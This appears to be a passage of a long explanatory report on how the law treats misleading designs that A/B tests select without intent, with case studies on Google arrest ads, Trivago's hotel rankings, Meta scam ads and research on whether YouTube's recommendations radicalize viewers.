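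A team that saw only a rise in sign-ups would probably not have actual knowledge. But if the team's company had received hundreds of complaints about unexpected charges, a court could find that the circumstances implied knowledge, even if nobody had connected the complaints to the test.

The last kind of penalty in the table requires actual knowledge, not just implied knowledge. The FTC therefore sends companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses, a letter describing practices it has already found unlawful, and relies on the letter to show that they knew those practices were unlawful.

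A company already under an FTC order loses much of this protection, because the agency can seek penalties for violating an order without proving knowledge. If Credit Karma again misstated its members' chances of approval, it could face penalties even for an honest mistake.

### California's rule on privacy choices

California has gone further than federal law in spelling out what happens when a company produces a dark pattern by accident. Its privacy statute defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", words that the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* quotes. A regulation under the statute then explains the role of intent. Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces its text, which has four steps:

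1. An interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially impairing users' choices.
2. The company's intent is "not determinative" but is "a factor to be considered".
3. If the company did not intend the effect, but knows of it and does not fix it, the interface may still be a dark pattern.
4. "Deliberate ignorance" of the effect may also count against the company.

California therefore does not ignore intent altogether, as the phrase "regardless of a business's intent" in the Dutch regulator's slides suggests.

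Suppose a weather app covered by the rule asks new users for permission to collect and sell their location. The original screen reads "Share your location for local forecasts. We also sell it to advertisers." To fit small phones, a copywriter keeps the first sentence and moves the second to a page behind a "Details" link. In an A/B test, 40% of users agree to the original and 55% to the short version. The software keeps the short version, and nobody asks why it won. Six months later, an analyst surveys 400 people who agreed and finds that 280 of them did not know the app sells their location.

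Before the survey, the company neither intended nor noticed the effect. That counts in its favor at the second step, but 70% of those surveyed misunderstood what they had agreed to, which is strong evidence of a substantial effect. If the screen is a dark pattern, the company "shall be in the position of never having obtained" consent. That would mean it sold location data without permission for six months, apparently including data from users who understood the screen.

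After the survey, the company knows about the problem. Restoring the missing sentence would not make earlier users' consent valid, but it would keep the company from collecting more invalid consent. If the company leaves the screen alone because of the revenue, the third step applies and its lack of intent is no longer much of an excuse. California's statute also sets a higher maximum fine for each intentional violation ($7,500 instead of $2,500, before adjustment for inflation). The analyst's report would help the state argue for the higher amount for anyone who agreed after the company received it.

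The fourth step would matter if a manager had cancelled the survey for fear of the results. A company that had never thought of running one would be careless rather than deliberately ignorant, but it would still be responsible for the effect.

The wording leaves some doubt about how the steps fit together. Under the first sentence, the effect alone is enough to make an interface a dark pattern, but the third says only that an interface with a known, unremedied effect "may" be one. If the effect were always enough, the rule would not need to mention knowledge. One sensible reading is that intent and knowledge decide the matter when it is unclear whether an effect is substantial.

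The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *California Announces Dark Patterns as an Enforcement Priority* says that dark patterns often emerge unintentionally, and gives an example that involves no testing. A company adds a privacy choice required by a new law to an old interface, and users can't find it. A rule that required intent would cover neither this case nor the weather app.

### Honest mistakes under European law

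The effect of a practice also matters under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A commercial practice is misleading if it either gives false information or "deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer", and is also likely to change a decision about a transaction. Even true wording can be misleading because of how the company presents it. Member states must ensure that their courts and authorities can stop misleading practices without proof of "intention or negligence".

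The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this strictly in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period an invoice covered. The customer relied on that date when cancelling and had to pay for additional service. The company said this was an administrative error affecting one customer. The Court held that it was still a misleading commercial practice, even though the company had not intended to mislead and the customer could have found the correct date. Intent could affect the size of the fine, as could how often the practice occurred and how much harm it did.

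A business can't defend a misleading practice by showing that it took care, either. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had guaranteed this by contract but then let rooms to a competitor. The Court held that a false claim could be a misleading practice whether or not the agency had met professional standards. A hotel site that had thoroughly checked its "Free cancellation" label would still be in breach if the label was likely to deceive the average guest.

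Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing, organizing or operating interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes dark patterns as practices that impair this ability "either on purpose or in effect". Courts can use a recital to interpret the articles, but it creates no obligation by itself.

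Those words clearly cover a design that nobody planned, but Article 25 applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. As in the United States, punishment requires more than a breach. The European Commission can fine a very large platform under the DSA only if the platform acted "intentionally or negligently". A platform could still be fined for a misleading test winner it failed to notice if a careful company would have noticed it.

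### Two rules that are not in force

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would extend the ban on deceptive interfaces to any business that deals with consumers online. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, but keep the directive's substance. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes the central prohibition, in Article 10, on interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The law would ban a list of patterns in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to that list. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

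The proposal could also matter for designs that win attention rather than sales. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". A notification that kept people using an app by promising a "live tracking" feature that did not exist might then be unlawful even if nobody spent anything. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the proposed rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

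In 2024, the US FTC tried to make companies ensure that canceling a subscription was at least as easy as signing up. An investigator could apply that standard by comparing the two processes, without having to prove intent or what customers believed. The rule never took full effect. A federal appeals court struck it down on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The ruling "rested entirely on procedure" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*), so it did not decide whether the rule went too far.

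The surviving federal rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans such as book clubs, which send goods unless the customer declines them in time. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to 25 sellers. The agency restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for public comments. After reviewing them, it could propose a new rule or take no further action (Covington, *FTC launches new rulemaking on the negative option rule*, 2026). Meanwhile, ROSCA still requires a "simple" way to cancel online subscriptions. New York City has its own rule, which took effect on October 1, 2026 and requires cancelling to be as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

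### Do effect-based rules go too far?

The best reason to judge interfaces by their effects is that software can select a misleading one without anyone intending to deceive. If the law required intent, a company could reduce its legal risk by automating its design choices and rarely checking the results. Rules based on effects remove that option. An Australian court applied such a rule to hotel offers selected by Trivago's algorithm.

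EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, wants the law to go further. It proposes a general duty of fairness that would cover "optimisation systems" as well as the screens they produce. Companies would also have to prove that their designs are fair. That requirement makes sense for a company that runs thousands of tests, because it has the losing variants and the complaints, while a regulator sees only the winning variant. It makes less sense for a small shop that has never run a test and has too few customers to measure what they understand.

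The DSA Observatory, a research project on EU platform law, instead proposes a standard of "digital professional diligence", which would hold companies to what a careful company would have done. It could require them to check winning variants before launch, whether or not a given winner turns out to mislead anyone.

Critics say the current rules are vague and inconsistent. The law firm Goodwin (2025) argues that a process meant to retain subscribers may count as manipulative under the DSA or data protection law but be allowed under the 2005 directive. Companies that want to comply have reason to object to this inconsistency. A list of banned patterns, like the one in the Digital Fairness Act, would give them more certainty, but A/B testing can produce a misleading design that is not on any list, so the EU would still need a general prohibition.

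Such rules could also punish ordinary persuasion if a change in behavior were enough for a violation, because every successful A/B test is evidence of such a change. The existing laws require more, such as a false belief or an impaired choice, and under the DSA's recital, legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves dark patterns. A cheerful picture of the sun in the weather app would have been persuasion if it had raised agreement from 40% to 45% while users still knew that the app sold their location.

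The boundary is less clear for repeated prompts, which can wear people down, or a faint "No" button, which they can miss, since neither gives them false information. None of these laws specifies how many people a design has to affect. "Substantially" and "materially" are matters of judgment, and statistical significance is a poor guide. With a million users in each group, a test would almost certainly detect a rise in same-day cancellations from 3.0% to 3.1%, but few people would call that substantial.

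### Does the law reward companies for not looking?

The analyst's survey worsened the weather app company's legal position, at least if the company had planned to keep the screen. Critics worry that this discourages companies from measuring harm. That depends on how the law sets penalties.

Suppose a misleading sign-up screen earns a company $1 million more than an honest one would. A regulator has a 10% chance of catching the company and making it repay the $1 million, possibly with a penalty. The table shows the company's expected gain, ignoring the cost of checking.

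| What the company does | $5 million penalty, only if it knew | $12 million penalty, only if it knew | $12 million penalty, whether or not it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | −$0.3 million |
| Checks and keeps the screen | $0.4 million | −$0.3 million | −$0.3 million |
| Checks and fixes the screen | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A company that cares only about money does best by never checking its screens if the penalty depends on knowledge, however large the penalty is. If the penalty applies whether or not the company knew, finding and fixing a misleading screen saves an expected $0.3 million. If one screen in five were misleading, checking would be worth up to $60,000 per screen, compared with leaving them all in place unchecked. The worry about measurement is therefore a better argument against penalties that depend on knowledge than against judging designs by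 their effects.

California's treatment of deliberate ignorance reduces the advantage of not checking, if regulators can prove the ignorance was deliberate. A similar provision in US telemarketing law covers people who help a seller break the rules and "consciously avoid" knowing about it. Neither provision does much about a company that never considered checking.

Even under an effect-based rule, companies have a reason to avoid measurement that the example leaves out. A survey can help a regulator prove what a screen did before the company fixed it, so running one may raise the chance of being held liable for past effects. Lawmakers can offset this by reducing penalties for companies that find a problem and correct it quickly. The EU's 2005 directive, as amended, already lists action to remedy the harm among the factors authorities should consider when setting a penalty.

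There seems to be no published research on how often companies avoid measuring harm for legal reasons. An Amazon vice president allegedly discouraged discussing accidental Prime sign-ups by email, possibly for fear of creating evidence, but the company still surveyed customers about them.

### Test logs as evidence

A winning score is weak evidence of knowledge by itself, but the rest of the log can strengthen it. If the weather app's team had recorded its hypothesis as "Fewer people will refuse if we move the sale to another page", that would suggest it had planned the effect. If the team had tracked how many users later turned off location sharing and had seen the number jump, that would suggest it had noticed a problem. A log can also help a company, for example if it records that the company rejected a more profitable version because users misunderstood it.

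Companies can respond by recording less or deleting old results. A duty to keep records, such as the one in Credit Karma's order, makes deleting them a violation in itself. But the order does not require any research, so a company worried about what it might find could become less willing to do research whose results it would have to keep.

A duty to investigate deals with that problem more directly. The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to consumer protection, and to keep the supporting documents for at least three years. A very large platform that never assessed these risks would therefore be breaking the law. But the platform carries out the assessment itself, and the DSA does not specifically require it to ask users whether they understood the screens that performed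 best in its A/B tests.

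## Automated ad systems choosing among human-written ads

In most A/B tests, one company writes the variants and picks the winner. In online advertising, advertisers write the ads, and software run by a platform such as Google or Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) decides which ones each person sees. A misleading ad can therefore reach millions of people without anyone at the platform reading it.

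### How an ad auction uses clicks

An advertiser on Google supplies search terms, one or more ad texts, and a bid for each click. When somebody searches for one of those terms, the software runs an auction among the advertisers who chose it. Google earns nothing from these ads unless someone clicks, so its expected income from showing an ad once is roughly:

Expected income = bid × predicted click-through rate

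Suppose advertiser A bids $2 per click and the software predicts that 1% of people will click, while advertiser B bids $1 with a predicted rate of 3%. A thousand showings would bring in $20 from A and $30 from B, so B wins with half the bid. In practice, Google combines the bid with a "quality score". According to *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2024), this score depends heavily on expected clicks, but also on how well the ad matches the search and on the page it links to. Google does not publish the formula.

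The software also chooses among an advertiser's own texts and increasingly shows the ones that get more clicks, much as a bandit algorithm does with headlines.

If a misleading text attracts 30% more clicks, it will tend to replace the advertiser's other texts, and the advertiser can also win the same auctions with a bid about 23% lower.

Charging by the click offers some protection against misleading ads. A shoe shop that tricks people into clicking has to pay for visitors who buy nothing, so it has a reason to drop the ad. That reason disappears if the advertiser makes money from the people it misleads.

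### "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?"

In 2012, a search for the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney could bring up an ad with the headline "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The ad came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, which had no arrest record for Sweeney. It also had none for a Latanya Farrell, the subject of another ad, but a customer had to pay a subscription fee to find that out.

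Searches for people called Jill produced neutral ads, even for some whose names had arrest records in the company's database. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) investigated whether this was part of a pattern. Sweeney took first names that earlier research had linked mainly to Black or white babies and searched online for real people who had them, which produced 2,184 full names. Photographs suggested that the first names were good indicators of race.

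Between September 24 and October 23, 2012, Sweeney searched for each name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's history before each search to keep earlier searches from influencing the ads. The searches turned up 5,337 ads, and Instant Checkmate placed more of them than any other company.

| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Share suggesting an arrest |
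|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black | 488 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White | 638 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black | 366 | 92% |
| Google.com | White | 66 | 80% |

Both differences are statistically significant. Sweeney's paper gives two totals for the arrest ads on Reuters.com, 544 and 599. The total of 599 matches the percentages in the table and the paper's counts of each ad text. The total of 544 seems to omit a text that appeared 55 times.

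Some names were exceptions. On Reuters.com, 81% of the company's ads for people called Dustin, a mostly white name, mentioned arrests, compared with 25% of those for people called Imani, a mostly Black name. The percentages also count ads whose wording suggests an arrest, whether or not the suggestion is true. The same ad may be accurate about one person and misleading about another.

### Did clicks cause the difference?

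Sweeney raised the possibility that Instant Checkmate had supplied roughly the same texts for everyone, but that people clicked on the arrest texts more often when the name sounded Black. Google's software would then have learned to show those texts more often with Black names. This could have happened without anyone at either company intending or noticing it.

The companies' statements fit this explanation. Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney that they had given Google the same text for groups of last names, not first names. A spokeswoman said the company had no technology to connect a name with a race, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Google said it did no racial profiling and that advertisers chose their own keywords, according to the BBC's *Google searches expose racial bias, says study of names*.

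But Sweeney could see only the ads that appeared, not the texts Instant Checkmate had submitted for each name or how often people clicked on them. The company might have submitted more arrest texts for Black names. Even grouping texts by last name could have produced a racial difference, because some last names are much more common among Black Americans. Sweeney also suggested that Google might have shown some texts more often because they were already in its caches, which store ads for quick delivery.

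Another difficulty with the click explanation is that most people's names attract few searches. When Lambrecht and Tucker later advertised on searches for 865 full names, their ads were shown an average of 51 times per name in six weeks. At the average click-through rate of about 0.55%, that is less than one click per name. Google's software would probably have had to combine clicks from many people's names to identify which text worked best for Black names. Instant Checkmate's ads may have attracted far more clicks, though, since they were about the person the user was searching for.

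Lambrecht and Tucker ran their experiment in 2019 to investigate the cause of Sweeney's result. They paired the first names from Sweeney's study with common last names and set up a separate Google ad campaign for each combination. Every campaign had the same ad, about federal government jobs, and the same maximum bid of $10 a click.

After six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for Black names were still eligible to appear on Google, compared with 11% of those for white names. How often people searched for each name explained the gap better than clicks did, since average click-through rates were almost identical (0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names). The average campaign had 13 showings for a Black name and 88 for a white name, so Google's software had more often collected enough data on the white names to rate the ad as poor and stop showing it. Once Lambrecht and Tucker accounted for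 the number of searches, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the original gap came from campaigns that had never appeared, most of which were for Black names. Without those campaigns, the figures were 19% and 11%.

Members of a minority group can see more bad ads because their group is small, even if the software applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose the software has to show an ad to 100 people in a group before rejecting it. That is a third of a group of 300, but only about 3% of a group of 3,000.

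This could help explain why Instant Checkmate's ads appeared on Google.com for 44% of the Black names in Sweeney's study but only 5% of the white names. It doesn't directly explain the difference in wording, because Lambrecht and Tucker used a single ad, so the software had no texts to choose between. If their mechanism did affect the wording, it did so differently from the way Sweeney proposed. The arrest texts could have been unpopular with everyone but kept running longer on searches for rarer names.

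The price of reaching people can also produce unequal results. In Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), software that minimized costs showed a job ad intended for both men and women to more men, because younger women were more expensive to advertise to. These experiments make it more plausible that the arrest ads had an unplanned cause, but only records from Google or Instant Checkmate could confirm it.

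### Trivago's top offer

The case of Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, is much better documented. For each hotel, Trivago displayed one booking site's offer more prominently than the rest. The company told Australians on television and on its website that it would help them find the cheapest rate.

Trivago earned most of its revenue from booking sites, which paid it a fee whenever someone clicked on their offers. The size of this fee was a significant factor in which offer the algorithm put on top, according to the law firm Ashurst. If one booking site charges A$299 for a room and pays Trivago A$3 a click, while another charges A$270 and pays A$1, Trivago earns more by highlighting the more expensive room unless the cheaper one would attract at least three times as many clicks.

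Trivago's own data showed that the top offer was more expensive than an available alternative in 66.8% of listings, according to *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads* by the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator. In one of the ACCC's examples, from April 2018, Trivago highlighted a $299 rate, and users had to click "More deals" to find a lower one.

The prices could all be accurate, but the display misled people because Trivago had promised to find cheap rooms and then gave the best position to offers that were often not the cheapest. Trivago also made those offers look better than they were. It often showed a higher price in red beside its recommended deal, but that price could be for a luxury room and the deal for a standard one, as Consumer NZ's *Trivago's price tactics breach fair trading laws* explains.

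Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Trivago in 2018. The Federal Court found in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and the company lost its appeal. In April 2022, the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million (ACCC, *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*).

Trivago admitted receiving about A$58 million in fees between December 2016 and September 2019 for clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, according to Travel Weekly (2022). Consumers overpaid by about A$38 million, according to The New Daily (2022). The penalty was smaller than those fees, but the fees overstate what Trivago gained from the misleading display, because it would have earned something from the cheaper offers too.

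An algorithm picked each offer, but people at Trivago decided how much weight it gave to the fees. They could have made that decision without wanting anyone to overpay. To notice the problem, though, they only had to know how the company made money and what its advertising had promised, and it is hard to believe that nobody knew both. Guests were less able to notice, because someone who booked the top offer without opening "More deals" might never learn that the same hotel had been cheaper elsewhere.

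### Meta and the scam ads

People who write scam ads do intend to deceive, and the delivery software then finds an audience for the ads. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles about internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects these articles.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos, and banned goods, including medical products. Another document estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

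According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were also likely to see more of them, because Meta's software selects ads to match each user's interests. The auction formula can produce this effect. Suppose an advertiser bids $2 a click for an investment scam, and the software predicts that a certain user has a 0.5% chance of clicking. The scam ad is then worth $10 per thousand showings and loses to a shoe shop's ad worth $20. If the user clicks on a similar ad and the prediction rises to 1.5%, the scam ad is worth $30 and starts to win. The software responds in the same way whether the user was fooled or merely curious, so the people who fall for scams most easily may see the most scam ads.

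Meta's software estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud, but the company banned the advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. From 2024, Meta made suspected fraudsters below that threshold pay more to win auctions. If it counted the investment scam's bid at half its value, for example, the scammer would have to bid more than $2.67, instead of $1.33, to beat the shoe shop. Some scammers would give up, while those who made enough from each victim would keep advertising and pay Meta more. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue after the change, which suggests that the penalty had some effect.

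According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. The manager in charge called this limit a "revenue guardrail", although Stone said it was not a hard limit. Unlike the guardrail at Bing, which stopped a team from raising revenue at the expense of users, this one limited how much revenue Meta would give up to protect them.

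Blocking ads in one country could also move the harm elsewhere. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers' identities, the software showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue and the harm would move with the ads.

Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's work against fraud. Stone said the 10% projection was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but Meta would not provide a corrected figure. The company also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

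The criticism of the projection is reasonable, since nobody outside Meta can check how it classified the ads. But a fall in user reports is weak evidence that fewer people are being deceived, because people don't report ads they believe and may stop reporting if nothing happens. According to another document, in 2023 Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about scammers who had messaged them.

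### Lawsuits over Meta's role

Rhode Island sued Meta in state court on October 22, 2026, over its alleged tolerance of scam ads (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026). It was the first US state to do so, after Santa Clara County, California, filed a similar suit (Now 93.3, *RI Attorney General Neronha Sues Meta For Fraudulent Advertisements*, 2026). The state wants penalties and restrictions on Meta's advertising practices.

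Rhode Island alleges that Meta profits from scam ads and has helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The second claim could matter because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from many lawsuits over content that other people provide, but not over content the platforms help develop. Meta's tools can now suggest new wording to advertisers, and did so when a Reuters reporter placed a test ad promising implausible returns.

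In another case, Meta has claimed immunity under Section 230, a claim the Consumer Federation of America disputes (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta has also argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

A class action reported in November alleges that Meta steered victims of cryptocurrency scams towards ads from fake services offering to recover their lost money (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). This would be consistent with how the documents describe personalization, but it is only an allegation.

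### Who wrote, chose and profited

| Case | Who wrote the words | What chose the display | Who earned money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest ads | Instant Checkmate | Google's software, from the texts supplied | Instant Checkmate, Google and sites that carried the ads |
| Trivago | Trivago made the promise, and booking sites set the prices | Trivago's ranking algorithm | Trivago and the booking sites |
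| Scam ads | Scammers | Meta's auction and personalization software | Scammers and Meta |

In all three cases, the company that ran the software earned money from clicks whether or not the people clicking had been misled. The advertisers could also profit from misled customers, so the cost of wasted clicks gave them little reason to stop.

The cases differ in what people knew. The arrest ads may have been an unplanned result of the ad system learning from clicks, but the evidence cannot rule out a decision by the advertiser. Trivago made the promise and controlled the ranking that broke it, so it could have discovered the problem from its own information. The people who wrote the scam ads planned the deception, and the documents indicate that Meta kept many of these ads running after its own systems had flagged the advertisers.

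Meta had an estimate of how likely each advertiser was to be a fraud, so "blind selection" is a poor description of its auction. An ordinary headline test has no measure of whether a headline misleads. If Meta's estimates were accurate, nine of every ten advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds were fraudulent. Under the 95% rule, all ten could keep advertising if they paid a higher price.

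## Do engagement-ranked feeds radicalize their users?

Meta's ad software showed more scam ads to people who had already clicked on one. Critics say social media feeds do something similar with political content. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes her proposal as one of the earliest versions of the idea.

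Feeds and "up next" lists come from recommenders, programs that choose or rank content for each user. The claim is that a recommender trained to maximize engagement leads people to more extreme or misleading content than they would otherwise choose, even though no engineer wants this. Engineers choose the metric, but *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that they have little control over the outcome, because people who want attention repeat whatever the algorithm rewards and the algorithm adapts to what people do.

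To test the claim, researchers have to separate exposure (what the feed shows), consumption (what people watch or read) and changes in belief. Someone could scroll past fifty recommendations for conspiracy videos, watch two and believe neither. Researchers also need to know what the same person would have watched without the recommender, which nobody can observe directly.

Extreme content is not necessarily misleading, either. A video calling for the abolition of prisons may be more accurate than a moderate politician's video. Most studies of feeds classify channels or posts by politics rather than accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about deception.

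### Following YouTube's recommendations

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for signs that people move from milder to more extreme channels. They compared media channels with three political communities. Members of the "Intellectual Dark Web" discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ, without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies supporting them, while the "alt-right" embraces them.

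"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" tracked people over time through 72 million comments on 349 channels. One group had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels in 2017. Of those who could still be tracked a year later, about 12% had commented on alt-right videos, compared with roughly 5% of people who had started with media channels. About 40% of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on channels in the two milder communities.

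Many people therefore moved towards the alt-right, but comments cannot show why. To examine the algorithm, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicks on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, this user reached an alt-right channel within five clicks about 4% of the time by following recommended channels, but only 0.05% of the time by following recommended videos. These recommendations were not based on anyone's viewing history, and the researchers warned that it was hard to infer the algorithm's role from them.

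In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues created 100,000 automated accounts, known as sock puppets, and gave each one a viewing history by having it watch 30 seconds of 100 videos of a single political leaning. The accounts then recorded their homepages and followed the up-next recommendation for 20 videos. An earlier version of the audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), argues that accounts without a history probably understate radicalization, because they don't trigger the feedback loop that real users experience.

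The recommendations reflected each account's history. The top video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of very-right accounts, compared with 24.1% of centrist ones. But the recommendations barely became more extreme as the accounts followed them. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average video moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts.

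Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. Even at 2% a step, a trail of 20 videos has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one such channel, and 36% of the accounts did encounter one.

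The list is broad, however, and includes socialist channels, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The accounts also accepted every recommendation, which real people don't do.

### What people watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues analyzed desktop browsing by 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In a typical month, about 0.05% of them got their YouTube news mainly from far-right channels. This group did not grow over the four years, although far-right videos rose from 0.17% to 0.30% of all viewing time. People in this group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right news on other websites.

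Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos were no more common late in a YouTube viewing session than early on, or in longer sessions than in shorter ones. We would expect both patterns if recommendations were pulling people to the far right. The page people had visited just before a far-right video was another YouTube video in 36% of cases and an outside website in 41%.

These results fit the idea that people were looking for such content, but they don't rule out an effect of the algorithm. Another 8% of far-right views followed a visit to YouTube's homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations, so the algorithm could have prompted 44% in total. The true figure could be higher, because the data missed some recommendations that opened in background tabs. The session test could not detect a change that happens over months, and 80% of sessions consisted of a single video.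 The overlap with far-right websites doesn't show which came first, since a YouTube channel can introduce viewers to a website.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans and what they watched between July and December 2020. 0.6% of the participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers of these channels tended to have scored high on hostile sexism and racial resentment in a survey two years earlier.

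Critics often say YouTube sends people down "rabbit holes", but seldom define the term. Chen and colleagues defined it with four conditions, which the table adds one at a time. "Alternative" channels are roughly those other researchers call "anti-woke".

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
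| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way, but 1% of American adults is more than two million people. The typical participant was also in the study for only about four months, and Chen and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

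The last two conditions treat a subscription as a sign that the person already wanted the content. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and then subscribed would not count as having fallen down a rabbit hole in 2020.

### Bots that imitate real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply the missing comparison between what people choose and what the recommender would choose for them. Their method has four steps:

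1. Take a real person's record of 120 YouTube videos.
2. Have four automated accounts watch the first 60, so that YouTube has the same information about each account.
3. Let one account continue with the person's next 60 videos. The others follow a rule, such as always playing the up-next video or picking at random from the sidebar or the homepage.
4. Score all the later videos for partisanship, and subtract the rule-following account's average from the person's.

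Suppose the person's later videos have an average score of 0.12 and the up-next account's average 0.05. The method attributes the 0.07 difference to the person's own preferences. If the up-next account's average had been higher than the person's, that would suggest the recommender was pushing people towards partisan content.

The researchers used 125 viewing records, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right content. On average, real people watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

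Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit, also worked on this study. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Horta Ribeiro as writing that someone who followed the algorithm at random "probably would consume less radical content" than usual.

This result is compatible with the sock-puppet audit. The very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos, and YouTube's top homepage recommendation to them was very right-wing 65.5% of the time. That is far more than a centrist account would get but less than the 100% in the accounts' viewing history, so YouTube can reinforce a political preference while still recommending a less one-sided mix than the viewer already watches.

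Neither comparison shows what people would watch if YouTube had no recommendations. The real viewing records already include videos that people found through the recommender, and years of recommendations may have shaped their tastes. Picking at random also ignores a viewer's interests. If one of 30 recommended videos is extreme, a bot picking at random chooses it about 3% of the time, but a person who finds it fascinating may choose it every time. The bots are good evidence that passively accepting recommendations leads to more moderate viewing, but weaker evidence that the heaviest viewers would have found the same videos without recommendations.

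The bots also tested YouTube in early 2023, after the company changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. The browsing panel covers earlier years but does not record what YouTube recommended. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody can recreate the older system. These studies therefore cannot show whether Tufekci's claim was right when she made it.

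### Twenty-three minutes of one-sided videos

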